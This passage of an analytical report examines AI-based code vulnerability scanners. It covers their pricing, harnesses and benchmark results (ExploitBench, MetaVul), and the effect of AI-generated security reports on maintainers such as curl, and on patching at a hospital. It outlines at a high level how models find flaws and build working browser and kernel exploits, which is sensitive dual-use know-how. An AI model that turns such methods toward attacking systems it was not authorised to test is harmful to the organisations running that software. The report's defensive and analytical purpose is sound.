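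Claude Security requires an Enterprise plan and a premium seat for each user, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf*. The scanner has no separate fee, but customers pay Anthropic's standard rates for the tokens it uses and can cap their spending. Until the end of 2026, eligible organisations can get credits of up to $25,000 a month for two months, so Anthropic evidently expects some customers to have large bills. Token costs had already surprised companies that tried Mythos early. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos finds far more vulnerabilities but drives sharply higher scanning costs*, reports that the model found about five times as many critical flaws as existing scanners, but that the expense made companies rethink their budgets.

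Small companies can get the scanner's packaged instructions but not the strongest model. In April Anthropic said that access for its cheaper Team and Max plans was coming soon, but in late October the hosted scanner was still only for Enterprise customers. Anyone who uses Claude Code can install a plugin version, which keeps the code in the user's own environment. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, however, the plugin runs on the models already included in the user's account, and only the hosted scanner uses Mythos. Customers of the hosted scanner can't require Anthropic to delete their data immediately, which Cornelißen considers a serious matter for a tool that reads a company's entire source code and maps its weak points.

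### Codex Security

OpenAI's scanner began as Aardvark, which entered private testing in October 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI relaunched it as Codex Security on March 6, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026). OpenAI called the release a research preview and offered it to ChatGPT customers on the Pro, Enterprise, Business and Edu plans, with the first month free. Individuals can buy the Pro plan, so access was wider than Anthropic's.

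The pipeline resembles Claude Security's. As OpenAI describes it, the scanner reads the repository and writes an editable threat model, then searches for flaws and ranks them by the harm they could do in that system. Where possible, it tests each suspected flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a trial attack can do no damage. It then proposes a patch. If a user changes a finding's severity, the scanner adjusts the threat model for later scans.

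Customers can improve the scanner's checking by setting up an environment that runs their own product. The scanner can then test a flaw against the working system and produce a proof of vulnerability, which further reduces false alarms. Testers build the same automatic verification into their evaluations, but scanner customers have to supply part of it themselves.

In the 30 days before the relaunch, the scanner checked 1.2 million commits (recorded code changes) from customers in the trial. It reported 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones, about one for every hundred commits. OpenAI also says false positive rates fell by more than half during the trial. Without a starting rate, that could mean a fall from 60% to just under 30%, for example, or from 10% to just under 5%. A small team would have far more false positives to check in the first case.

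Codex Security is also available as a plugin. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the plugin on individual code changes with GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that each scan cost $3.74 on average. At that price, scanning 20 changes a day would cost about $75.

### The harness Anthropic gives to security teams

In May 2026 Anthropic began offering qualifying customers the tools that it and its Glasswing partners had used with Mythos Preview. One is a set of "skills", reusable instructions for common tasks. Another is a harness that maps the code, starts subagents to scan it, triages their findings and writes reports. The last is a threat model builder, which identifies likely targets so that the model works on those first. Cisco, a Glasswing partner, has published the specification for its own system so that others can build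 similar ones.

The tools are meant to get the best performance out of public models with little set-up, but customers' security teams have to request them from Anthropic.

### A one-paragraph prompt

Anthropic's account of its own searches suggests that a strong model needs little of this. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a harness with only a few steps:

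1. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container with no internet connection.
2. Claude ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads data from the internet might get a 5.
3. Separate copies of Claude Code each take one file, starting with the highest-ranked. The prompt is a paragraph that amounts to asking for a vulnerability in the program.
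4. Each copy reads the code, runs the program to test its suspicions, and either reports that it found nothing or writes up a flaw with a proof.
5. A final copy of the model reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and interesting.

In the invented document library, the model would probably give a 5 to the file that reads the page width, because that file handles data from strangers. The model would then have chosen where to look without a security researcher's help.

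The searches needed many attempts. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

Carlini and colleagues had used the same harness with earlier models, so the new results are probably due to Mythos Preview itself. They had also asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete attack by morning.

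The prompt was simple, but the researchers had made expert choices before they wrote it. They focused on memory flaws partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm them automatically and partly because their team knew how to check them. They also hired professionals to review the most serious reports.

### What ExploitBench says about tuning

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), the test of attack-writing, also compares a model working alone with the same model under light supervision. It covers 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, the patch that fixed the flaw, and up to 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use. An automatic grader checks for 16 capabilities, which range from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses.

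In the supervised version, according to Cheng and colleagues, the harness occasionally sends the model messages to encourage it to continue if it stops early and to warn it to finish when it is about to run out of turns. Mythos Preview demonstrated an average of 9.55 of the 16 capabilities without the messages and 9.90 with them, The Decoder reports in *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*.

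Without any messages, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the flaws to run its own code. The supervised attempts bring the total to 21, but each version of the test gave the model three tries at every flaw, so the extra tries alone could explain the three additional successes.

The messages contained no advice about V8 or hacking, so the experiment tested only whether the model needed help with persistence and pacing. In both versions, the model had a debugger, nine ready-made builds of V8, and a grader it could use without limit. Experts had already provided the tools and the verification, and the patch showed where the flaw was, so the result doesn't show that tuning no longer matters. Measuring how much that preparation helped would require removing it, as Meta's bare prompt did in the comparison with Naptime.

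Another part of the same study suggests that the harness can still matter. GPT-5.5, a rival to Mythos Preview, fully succeeded only in a proprietary harness, OpenAI's command-line tool. In the standard harness, it used one flaw to redirect the program's execution but could not run its own code. Lee and Brumley also found that the coaching messages helped some models and hurt others. They concluded that coaching mainly saves time and money, and that a model can reach a capability without it.

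Few defenders could afford to repeat the test. The Mythos Preview run cost $36,428 for 122 attempts, or about $300 each. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per attempt in OpenAI's tool but made much less progress.

### The same model in different harnesses

Three studies from October 2026 offer more direct evidence, because each kept the model the same and changed what surrounded it.

Yang and colleagues gave agents 265 real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. An agent could read the change and the rest of the code, and it earned credit only if it explained what caused the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the explanations.

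In *MetaVul*, Ceka, Garg and colleagues (2026) automated the tuning. Over several rounds, a model examined the code that a simple harness had misjudged, rewrote the harness, and tested it again. The test used pairs made up of a flawed function and its repaired version. A pair counted only if the model flagged the flawed function and cleared the repaired one.

*How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) tested an AI coding tool on 19 applications, both with its packaged security-review instructions and with different ones. The benchmark comes from Snyk, which sells code scanners and competes with AI agents.

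| Study | Model | Change | Flaws found or pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Plain Codex to Codex Security | From 55.8% to 47.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | Plain Claude Code to Anthropic's Defending Code harness | Up 7.7 percentage points |
| Ceka and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Starting harness to tuned harness | Up 8.4 points on new code |
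| Ceka and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Starting harness to the one tuned for Opus 4.6 | Up 14.7 points on new code |
| *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* | Same tool throughout | Packaged instructions to replacement | From 83 to 93 of 105 |

Harnesses evidently still matter, but a product made for security isn't always better than a general one. Codex Security cost about five times as much as plain Codex but found fewer flaws, mostly because it more often reported nothing. That may be deliberate, since OpenAI designed it to reduce false alarms. Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so it is unclear whether Codex Security avoided enough of them to justify the flaws it missed.

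Anthropic's Defending Code harness, by contrast, found six flaws that no model had found in a plain harness. But each of the six reports containing those flaws listed more than a dozen findings, which gave reviewers more to read. The harness also cost about ten times as much as plain Claude Code.

In the Snyk study, the AI reviewer found more flaws with the replacement instructions than with the packaged ones, at 63% of the cost and with about the same precision. The packaged instructions rule out or restrict some types of flaw, which a customer might not notice. This was a single run, and Snyk has an interest in showing weaknesses in packaged AI reviewers, but a customer could repeat the experiment cheaply.

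The automatic tuning in *MetaVul* raised Opus 4.6's score by 23.3 points on the examples used for tuning but only 8.4 on new ones, so much of the improvement was specific to the tuning examples. The gains came mainly from fewer false alarms, and the tuned harnesses missed more real flaws. Still, the harness tuned for Opus 4.6 helped the newer Opus 5 without further work. If this holds up elsewhere, a defender might not need an expert to write the prompts, but would still need examples with known answers to tune on.

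A study of general programming found no such benefit. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models in three harnesses on 58 series of coding requests. None of the harnesses raised any model's success rate above its rate in a basic harness. Tuning may help more with finding flaws than with ordinary programming, perhaps because a programmer's instructions state the goal, while a security reviewer has to decide what counts as a flaw.

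### A newer model against a better harness

In the one study that allows a close comparison, changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the harness. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, in the same plain version of Codex. GPT-6 Sol found 76.2% of the flaws, 20 percentage points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost slightly less per scan. The small model GPT-6 Luna found 55.5%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, for about two cents per scan.

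A company that upgraded its model and ignored the specialised harnesses would have done well on this test. The Snyk study also suggests that the choice of model matters a lot. In a harness called DeepSec, one model found 37 of 56 flaws and another found only one, although both had the same list of candidates to examine.

Benchmark results over time also suggest that the model matters more than the harness. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that the share of flaws models find on CyberGym rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But builders also improved their harnesses over that period, and some versions of the CyberGym tasks include hints about the flaw.

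### Choosing where to look

Most of these tests leave out the search for where a flaw might be, which may be the part of the work experts do best. Yang and colleagues supplied the change that contained the flaw, and no change touched more than 30 files. Ceka and colleagues supplied a single function, so the model had nothing to search but also couldn't consult the surrounding code. ExploitBench supplied the patch. The Snyk study came closer to a real search because it covered whole applications, but DeepSec's models still worked from a list of candidates.

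Most misses were errors of diagnosis when models were given the location. In 68% of the misses that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent reported a problem in the right file but described a different flaw. The agents found the right file because the code change they were given almost always included it. If they had searched a whole repository instead, they would presumably have missed some of those files.

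*CyberGym-E2E* left the search to the model, on a small budget, and found that models had more trouble discovering flaws than patching them. Anthropic's searches with Mythos Preview show that a model can choose its own targets within a project when it has a much larger budget. Ranking the files takes one simple instruction, and the thousand runs on OpenBSD could make up for many bad guesses about where to look. A defender with $50 to spend has much more to gain than one with a large budget from a person who knows which few files to search.

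Someone also has to decide which projects to scan and which flaws would hurt the organisation. Vanta's staff contributed this judgment when they rewrote the threat model, but none of the tests measured it. OpenAI and Anthropic both let users edit the threat model, which suggests that they don't expect the AI model to get it right alone.

### Where the expertise goes

The evidence fits both the view that better models close the gap and the view that experts are still necessary, because they apply to different parts of the job. For reading code and testing suspected flaws, a current model in a plain harness does most of what a specially built system did in 2024. A customer who can pay for many attempts probably loses little without a prompting expert, and a good packaged harness might recover a further 5 to 15 percentage points.

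Checking findings has become a larger share of the work. Memory flaws are easier to check because a sanitizer can confirm them. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, every one was real. Sanitizers can't confirm logic errors, and models are also worse at finding them. Models found about half of the logic errors and nearly three-quarters of the memory flaws, averaged over the agents that Yang and colleagues tested.

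Judging severity is also harder to automate. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors agreed exactly with 89% of the 198 severity ratings they reviewed. Agreement was weaker in Anthropic's larger May sample, where the model overrated about three in ten of the real flaws.

Chainguard reports in *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, 2026) that Athena, its system for collecting AI findings, has taken in more than 40,000 findings and produced over 2,000 patches. It says that disclosing the flaws responsibly has been harder than writing the fixes. Chainguard sells secured versions of open-source software and benefits from alarm about this backlog, but its experience matches Anthropic's.

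## Maintainers and small organisations: what reaches the typical defender

A finding that gets through the backlogs at Anthropic and Chainguard adds to a maintainer's workload, which has grown quickly. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for people who have just received a security report, cites a count of 88,601 new entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities by October 29, 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The people who handle the ones in open-source software are mostly unpaid volunteers.

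Reports also arrive in bursts. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). By March 2026, some projects were getting hundreds at once. Many of the senders could not answer the maintainers' questions, which suggested that an AI model had done the searching.

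### curl: from bad reports to too many good ones

The curl project makes a download tool and a library, libcurl, that other programs use to transfer data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that a team of seven experienced maintainers was getting three or four security reports a week in September 2025. Assessing one took from hours to several days and usually involved more than one person. Only a small fraction turned out to be real vulnerabilities.

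Some of the worst reports described flaws that an AI model had made up. The curl project stopped paying rewards for valid reports, hoping to remove the incentive to send bogus ones. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) adds that curl stopped accepting reports through HackerOne. The project returned to HackerOne a month later because GitHub and email had worked less well than expected, but it did not bring back the rewards.

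Stenberg (2026) reports in *ignore the slop* that the invented flaws have practically disappeared since spring 2026. Ending the rewards may have helped, but better models probably helped more, because people kept sending AI-assisted reports after the rewards ended. By October curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all made with some help from AI. They were typically accurate and often included a good proof of vulnerability, which used to be hard for reporters to produce.

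This made the maintainers' work harder. They can close an invented report once they recognise it as false, but a correct one needs a severity rating, a patch and a public notice. Stenberg was spending hours a day on reports in April, according to a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The reports are also repetitive and run to hundreds of lines. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, people should now explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-written text.

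Most of the flaws are minor. As of May 2026, curl had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. But it can't ignore the minor ones, because someone else could register them through the catalogue's appeals process.

Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public and has kept only the more serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, described this as a survival measure for maintainers near their limit. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Outsiders can now help assess the public reports and check the fixes. Many researchers already had their models look for similar mistakes near each fix after its release, much as Big Sleep did with SQLite, and Stenberg would prefer them to do this before the release. However, attackers get slightly more time to exploit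 a minor flaw before users have the fix.

### Forty-five reports in one email

In late October curl signed up for OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service. According to Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, the service uses Mythos and other Claude models to search open-source projects and sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes. On November 5 curl received a single automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. At the rate curl received reports in September 2025, 45 would have taken 11 to 15 weeks to arrive.

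VulnCheck's figure of 19 rejections among 34 reports dates from November 9, when the maintainers had still to assess nine of the 34. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the first verdicts on all 45, nine days later:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Most of the rejected reports were therefore not false alarms. The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), close to the 94% accuracy Anthropic reports for findings its security firms have checked. But only 11% of the reports were vulnerabilities by curl's standards, which matters more to someone who has to handle each report as a possible vulnerability.

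Some of the difference arises because curl has been raising its requirements for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. Anthropic's scanner had also rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. Even so, 80% of its reports were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but that the scanner far too readily classified bugs as vulnerabilities.

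Many of the findings came with a patch. A few patches were almost exactly right for curl, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. The completely wrong report described the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it described.

The team dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems within two weeks, which presumably made curl a little better. But Stenberg notes that AI tends to find bugs no user has ever run into, and that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

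anderegg.ca's *On curl and Mythos* (2026) reports that an earlier search with Claude Mythos, in May, found a single flaw in curl, of low impact, after false positives were removed. The rise from one to five could come from newer models, more runs or newer code. Either way, many people had already examined curl closely, and better elicitation now finds mostly small problems there. A neglected library probably has more serious undiscovered flaws, but it also has fewer people to fix them. curl has a security team and a few developers who earn money from curl support, while the volunteer with the document library has neither a team nor that income.

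### The MDASH pilot

Microsoft and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, tried doing more of the work before contacting maintainers. Their pilot used Codename MDASH, Microsoft's AI system for finding flaws. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that it reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. The Taiwanese outlet behind 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes the steps:

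1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code.
2. GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates.
3. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab checked by hand that each remaining flaw was real and worked out how to fix it.
4. The maintainers received a private report with the recommended fix.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one raw finding in 20 reached a maintainer. The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. Users download their software more than 20 billion times a month, so a single fix can reach many people.

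The manual checks took about two days per project, or 12 days in all. That works out to roughly an hour for each report sent if it means one person's working days, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers spent two days on every project. Microsoft can easily spare that time, but a volunteer with 16 or 17 reports to check would need between two and 14 working days.

By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws (56%), compared with 12% for Anthropic's open-source reports. The MDASH projects received on average more than twice as many reports each as the 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard, so a lighter load does not explain the higher rate. Better-prepared reports are a plausible reason, but they may not be the only one. All six projects had received support from a GitHub security fund, so they were probably better organised than most, and nobody sent a comparable group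 the same findings without the recommended fixes.

An ImageMagick maintainer said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on the fix. At that rate, reading and understanding the 99 reports would have taken 50 to 99 hours. The maintainer said reports with checked recommendations were much quicker to handle. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended entirely on how much time maintainers had.

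Only 14 of the 55 fixes were in an official release by mid-November. The other 41 were in the projects' code but had not yet reached people who install official releases. Some of this delay is normal, since projects usually collect several changes into one release.

Microsoft had similar results with a much larger project. Zhang (2026) says in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* that researchers using MDASH sent 59 reports to the kernel's developers, who merged 38 fixes. The researchers also built eight working attacks that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine, so at least some of these flaws were far more serious than curl's.

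### Patches that only look like fixes

A recommended fix saves a maintainer time only if it is correct. In 2026 a research group at the password-manager company 1Password tested how well language models repair new, serious flaws in a study called FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"). Keith Hoodlet, who heads the group, explained the design to Bressers (2026) in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*.

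The group started in May and chose six vulnerabilities serious enough that a defender would want to fix them quickly, perhaps with a model's help. Their average score was about 9.1 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. They also had to be recent, so that the fixes were unlikely to be in a model's training data, and the oldest dated from March.

About half the patches failed. With only six flaws in the sample, one or two unusually hard ones could change that share considerably, but the result is similar to the one for DARPA's planted flaws, where two basic agents each repaired about half. Newer models may do better than those of spring 2026, but a maintainer can't tell from a patch's appearance whether it works.

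The invented document library shows how a bad patch can pass its checks. Suppose the proof of vulnerability is a file with a stated page width of 10 but 500 bytes of data. A model's patch makes the library reject any file with a stated width below 20. The proof no longer causes a crash, and the library's own tests still pass because none of them uses such a narrow page. But a file with a stated width of 30 and 500 bytes of data still overruns the memory, and customers can no longer open scans of narrow receipts.

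A careful maintainer would therefore try variations on the proof, open some unusual but legitimate documents, and read the patch to see whether it compares the two lengths. The same mistake may occur elsewhere in the code. A second model can help with much of this, but somebody has to know what the library is supposed to accept.

### Free instructions and small grants

OpenSSF (2026) published a free guide in October for developers who want to find and fix vulnerabilities with AI. It avoids depending on any particular product and covers the whole job, from preparing the code and tools to releasing the fix. Much of its advice is expert tuning written down for people who have no expert:

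- Start with a short prompt to a reasonably good model and a hint about where to look, without waiting for access to the best models.
- Use separate steps to find flaws and to confirm them, because an agent that does both at once often talks itself out of real vulnerabilities.
- Repeat the search, with different approaches, until new runs stop finding anything useful.
- Have a person review every AI-written patch, and run automated tests on it, before merging it.
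- Turn each fixed flaw into a test, so that it can't quietly come back.

Much of this advice matches how Anthropic's researchers and Chrome's engineers search for flaws, and volunteers can now get it for free. Applying it still takes time because the guide also calls for a sandbox, logs, a threat model and automated tests, some of which a small project may have to build first. OpenSSF plans to turn the guide into an online course.

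Some projects get more direct help. GitHub's fund, which also supported the six MDASH projects, spent more than $500,000 on 50 projects in its fourth round, or about $10,000 each. It gave the maintainers access to security experts and AI tools as well, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. That could help a small project substantially, but Anthropic alone has sent reports to more than 13 times as many projects.

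### Organisations that run other people's software

A small firm, hospital or utility mostly runs software that someone else wrote. It often doesn't have the source code and usually couldn't change the program if it found a flaw, so it depends on its suppliers for fixes.

Even finding the right supplier can be hard. Stenberg describes meeting IT staff from a very large American power infrastructure company. Their vulnerability scanner had flagged an old copy of libcurl in a Windows system folder, and they asked curl's developers to help them update it. The developers declined because such a copy normally comes with another company's product, and replacing it by hand can break that product. The update has to come from whoever supplied the copy.

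This company had IT staff and a scanner and knew about the flaws, but it still contacted the wrong people. One case can't show how common the problem is, though a smaller organisation would have fewer people to sort it out. The scanner's warning may also have been less urgent than it looked, because a product that includes libcurl might never use the faulty part. Finding out takes someone who knows both the product and libcurl.

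Suppliers can also miss fixes. Many projects maintain older versions for customers who can't switch to the newest one, and a developer has to copy each security fix into every supported version. The security researcher Roi Nisimi looks for "backport gaps", where a fix is in a project's main code but missing from a released version. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, says that finding these gaps used to be very hard and is now very easy. A supplier could use the same method to check its own products, but an attacker could also use it to find customers who are still exposed, using the public fix to understand the flaw.

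Attackers are getting faster at using public hints about security flaws. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn these hints into working attacks. Keeping quiet about a flaw until the fix is ready therefore gives less protection than it used to, and projects need to patch and release more quickly.

The number of flaws is another problem. At 100,000 new catalogue entries a year, a team that tried to read them all would face about 270 a day, which would take four and a half hours at one minute each. Nearly all of them concern software the hospital doesn't have, and an ordinary model on general sale could probably do most of the sorting cheaply, without a special harness or access to restricted models. But it would need an accurate list of what the hospital runs, including the libraries inside each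 product, which only the suppliers can provide.

### A two-person IT team

Suppose the hospital that depends on the document library has two IT staff, who also look after the printers, passwords and phones. The table follows the page-width flaw from the first search to the installed fix, using invented times. The last column assumes that everyone who works on the code has a strong model in a good harness.

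| Step | Who does it | Days before | Days with better elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Outside researchers | 60 | 2 |
| Confirm and report it | Outside researchers | 5 | 1 |
| Understand the report and write the patch | The volunteer | 14 | 7 |
| Publish a new version of the library | The volunteer | 21 | 21 |
| Build the new version into the records software and test it | The records company | 45 | 35 |
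| Notice, test and install the update | The hospital's IT team | 30 | 30 |
| Total | | 175 | 96 |

The whole process takes 45% less time, mostly because the first two steps are faster. Defenders now find the flaw about two months sooner, which helps if attackers are looking for it too.

The hospital gains much less after the volunteer adds the patch to the library's public code. From that day, it stays exposed for another 96 days in the first case and 86 in the second, a reduction of about 10%. If attackers used to need a month to turn a patch into an attack and now need a day, the time they have to use it on the hospital rises from 66 days to 85.

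More discoveries upstream don't necessarily mean more work for the IT team. If the records company puts 20 fixes into one monthly update, installing it takes about as long as installing a single fix. But if each fix arrives separately, or needs its own test with the hospital's other systems, the two staff will soon fall behind.

The records company could save more time than the table assumes. It has the source code and can run the program, so it could use a product like CodeMender or Claude Security to check whether the flaw affects its software and to test the new version. It would still need to know that the library is in its product and have someone available to approve the release.

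Better elicitation would hardly shorten the hospital's own 30 days. A model could alert the team to the update and summarise the changes, but the team still has to test it, agree on a time with the wards and be ready to undo it if something breaks. A spare machine for testing and a fixed night each month for updates might cut this step from 30 days to 7. That would shorten the hospital's exposure by 23 days, more than twice what better elicitation saved after the patch became public.
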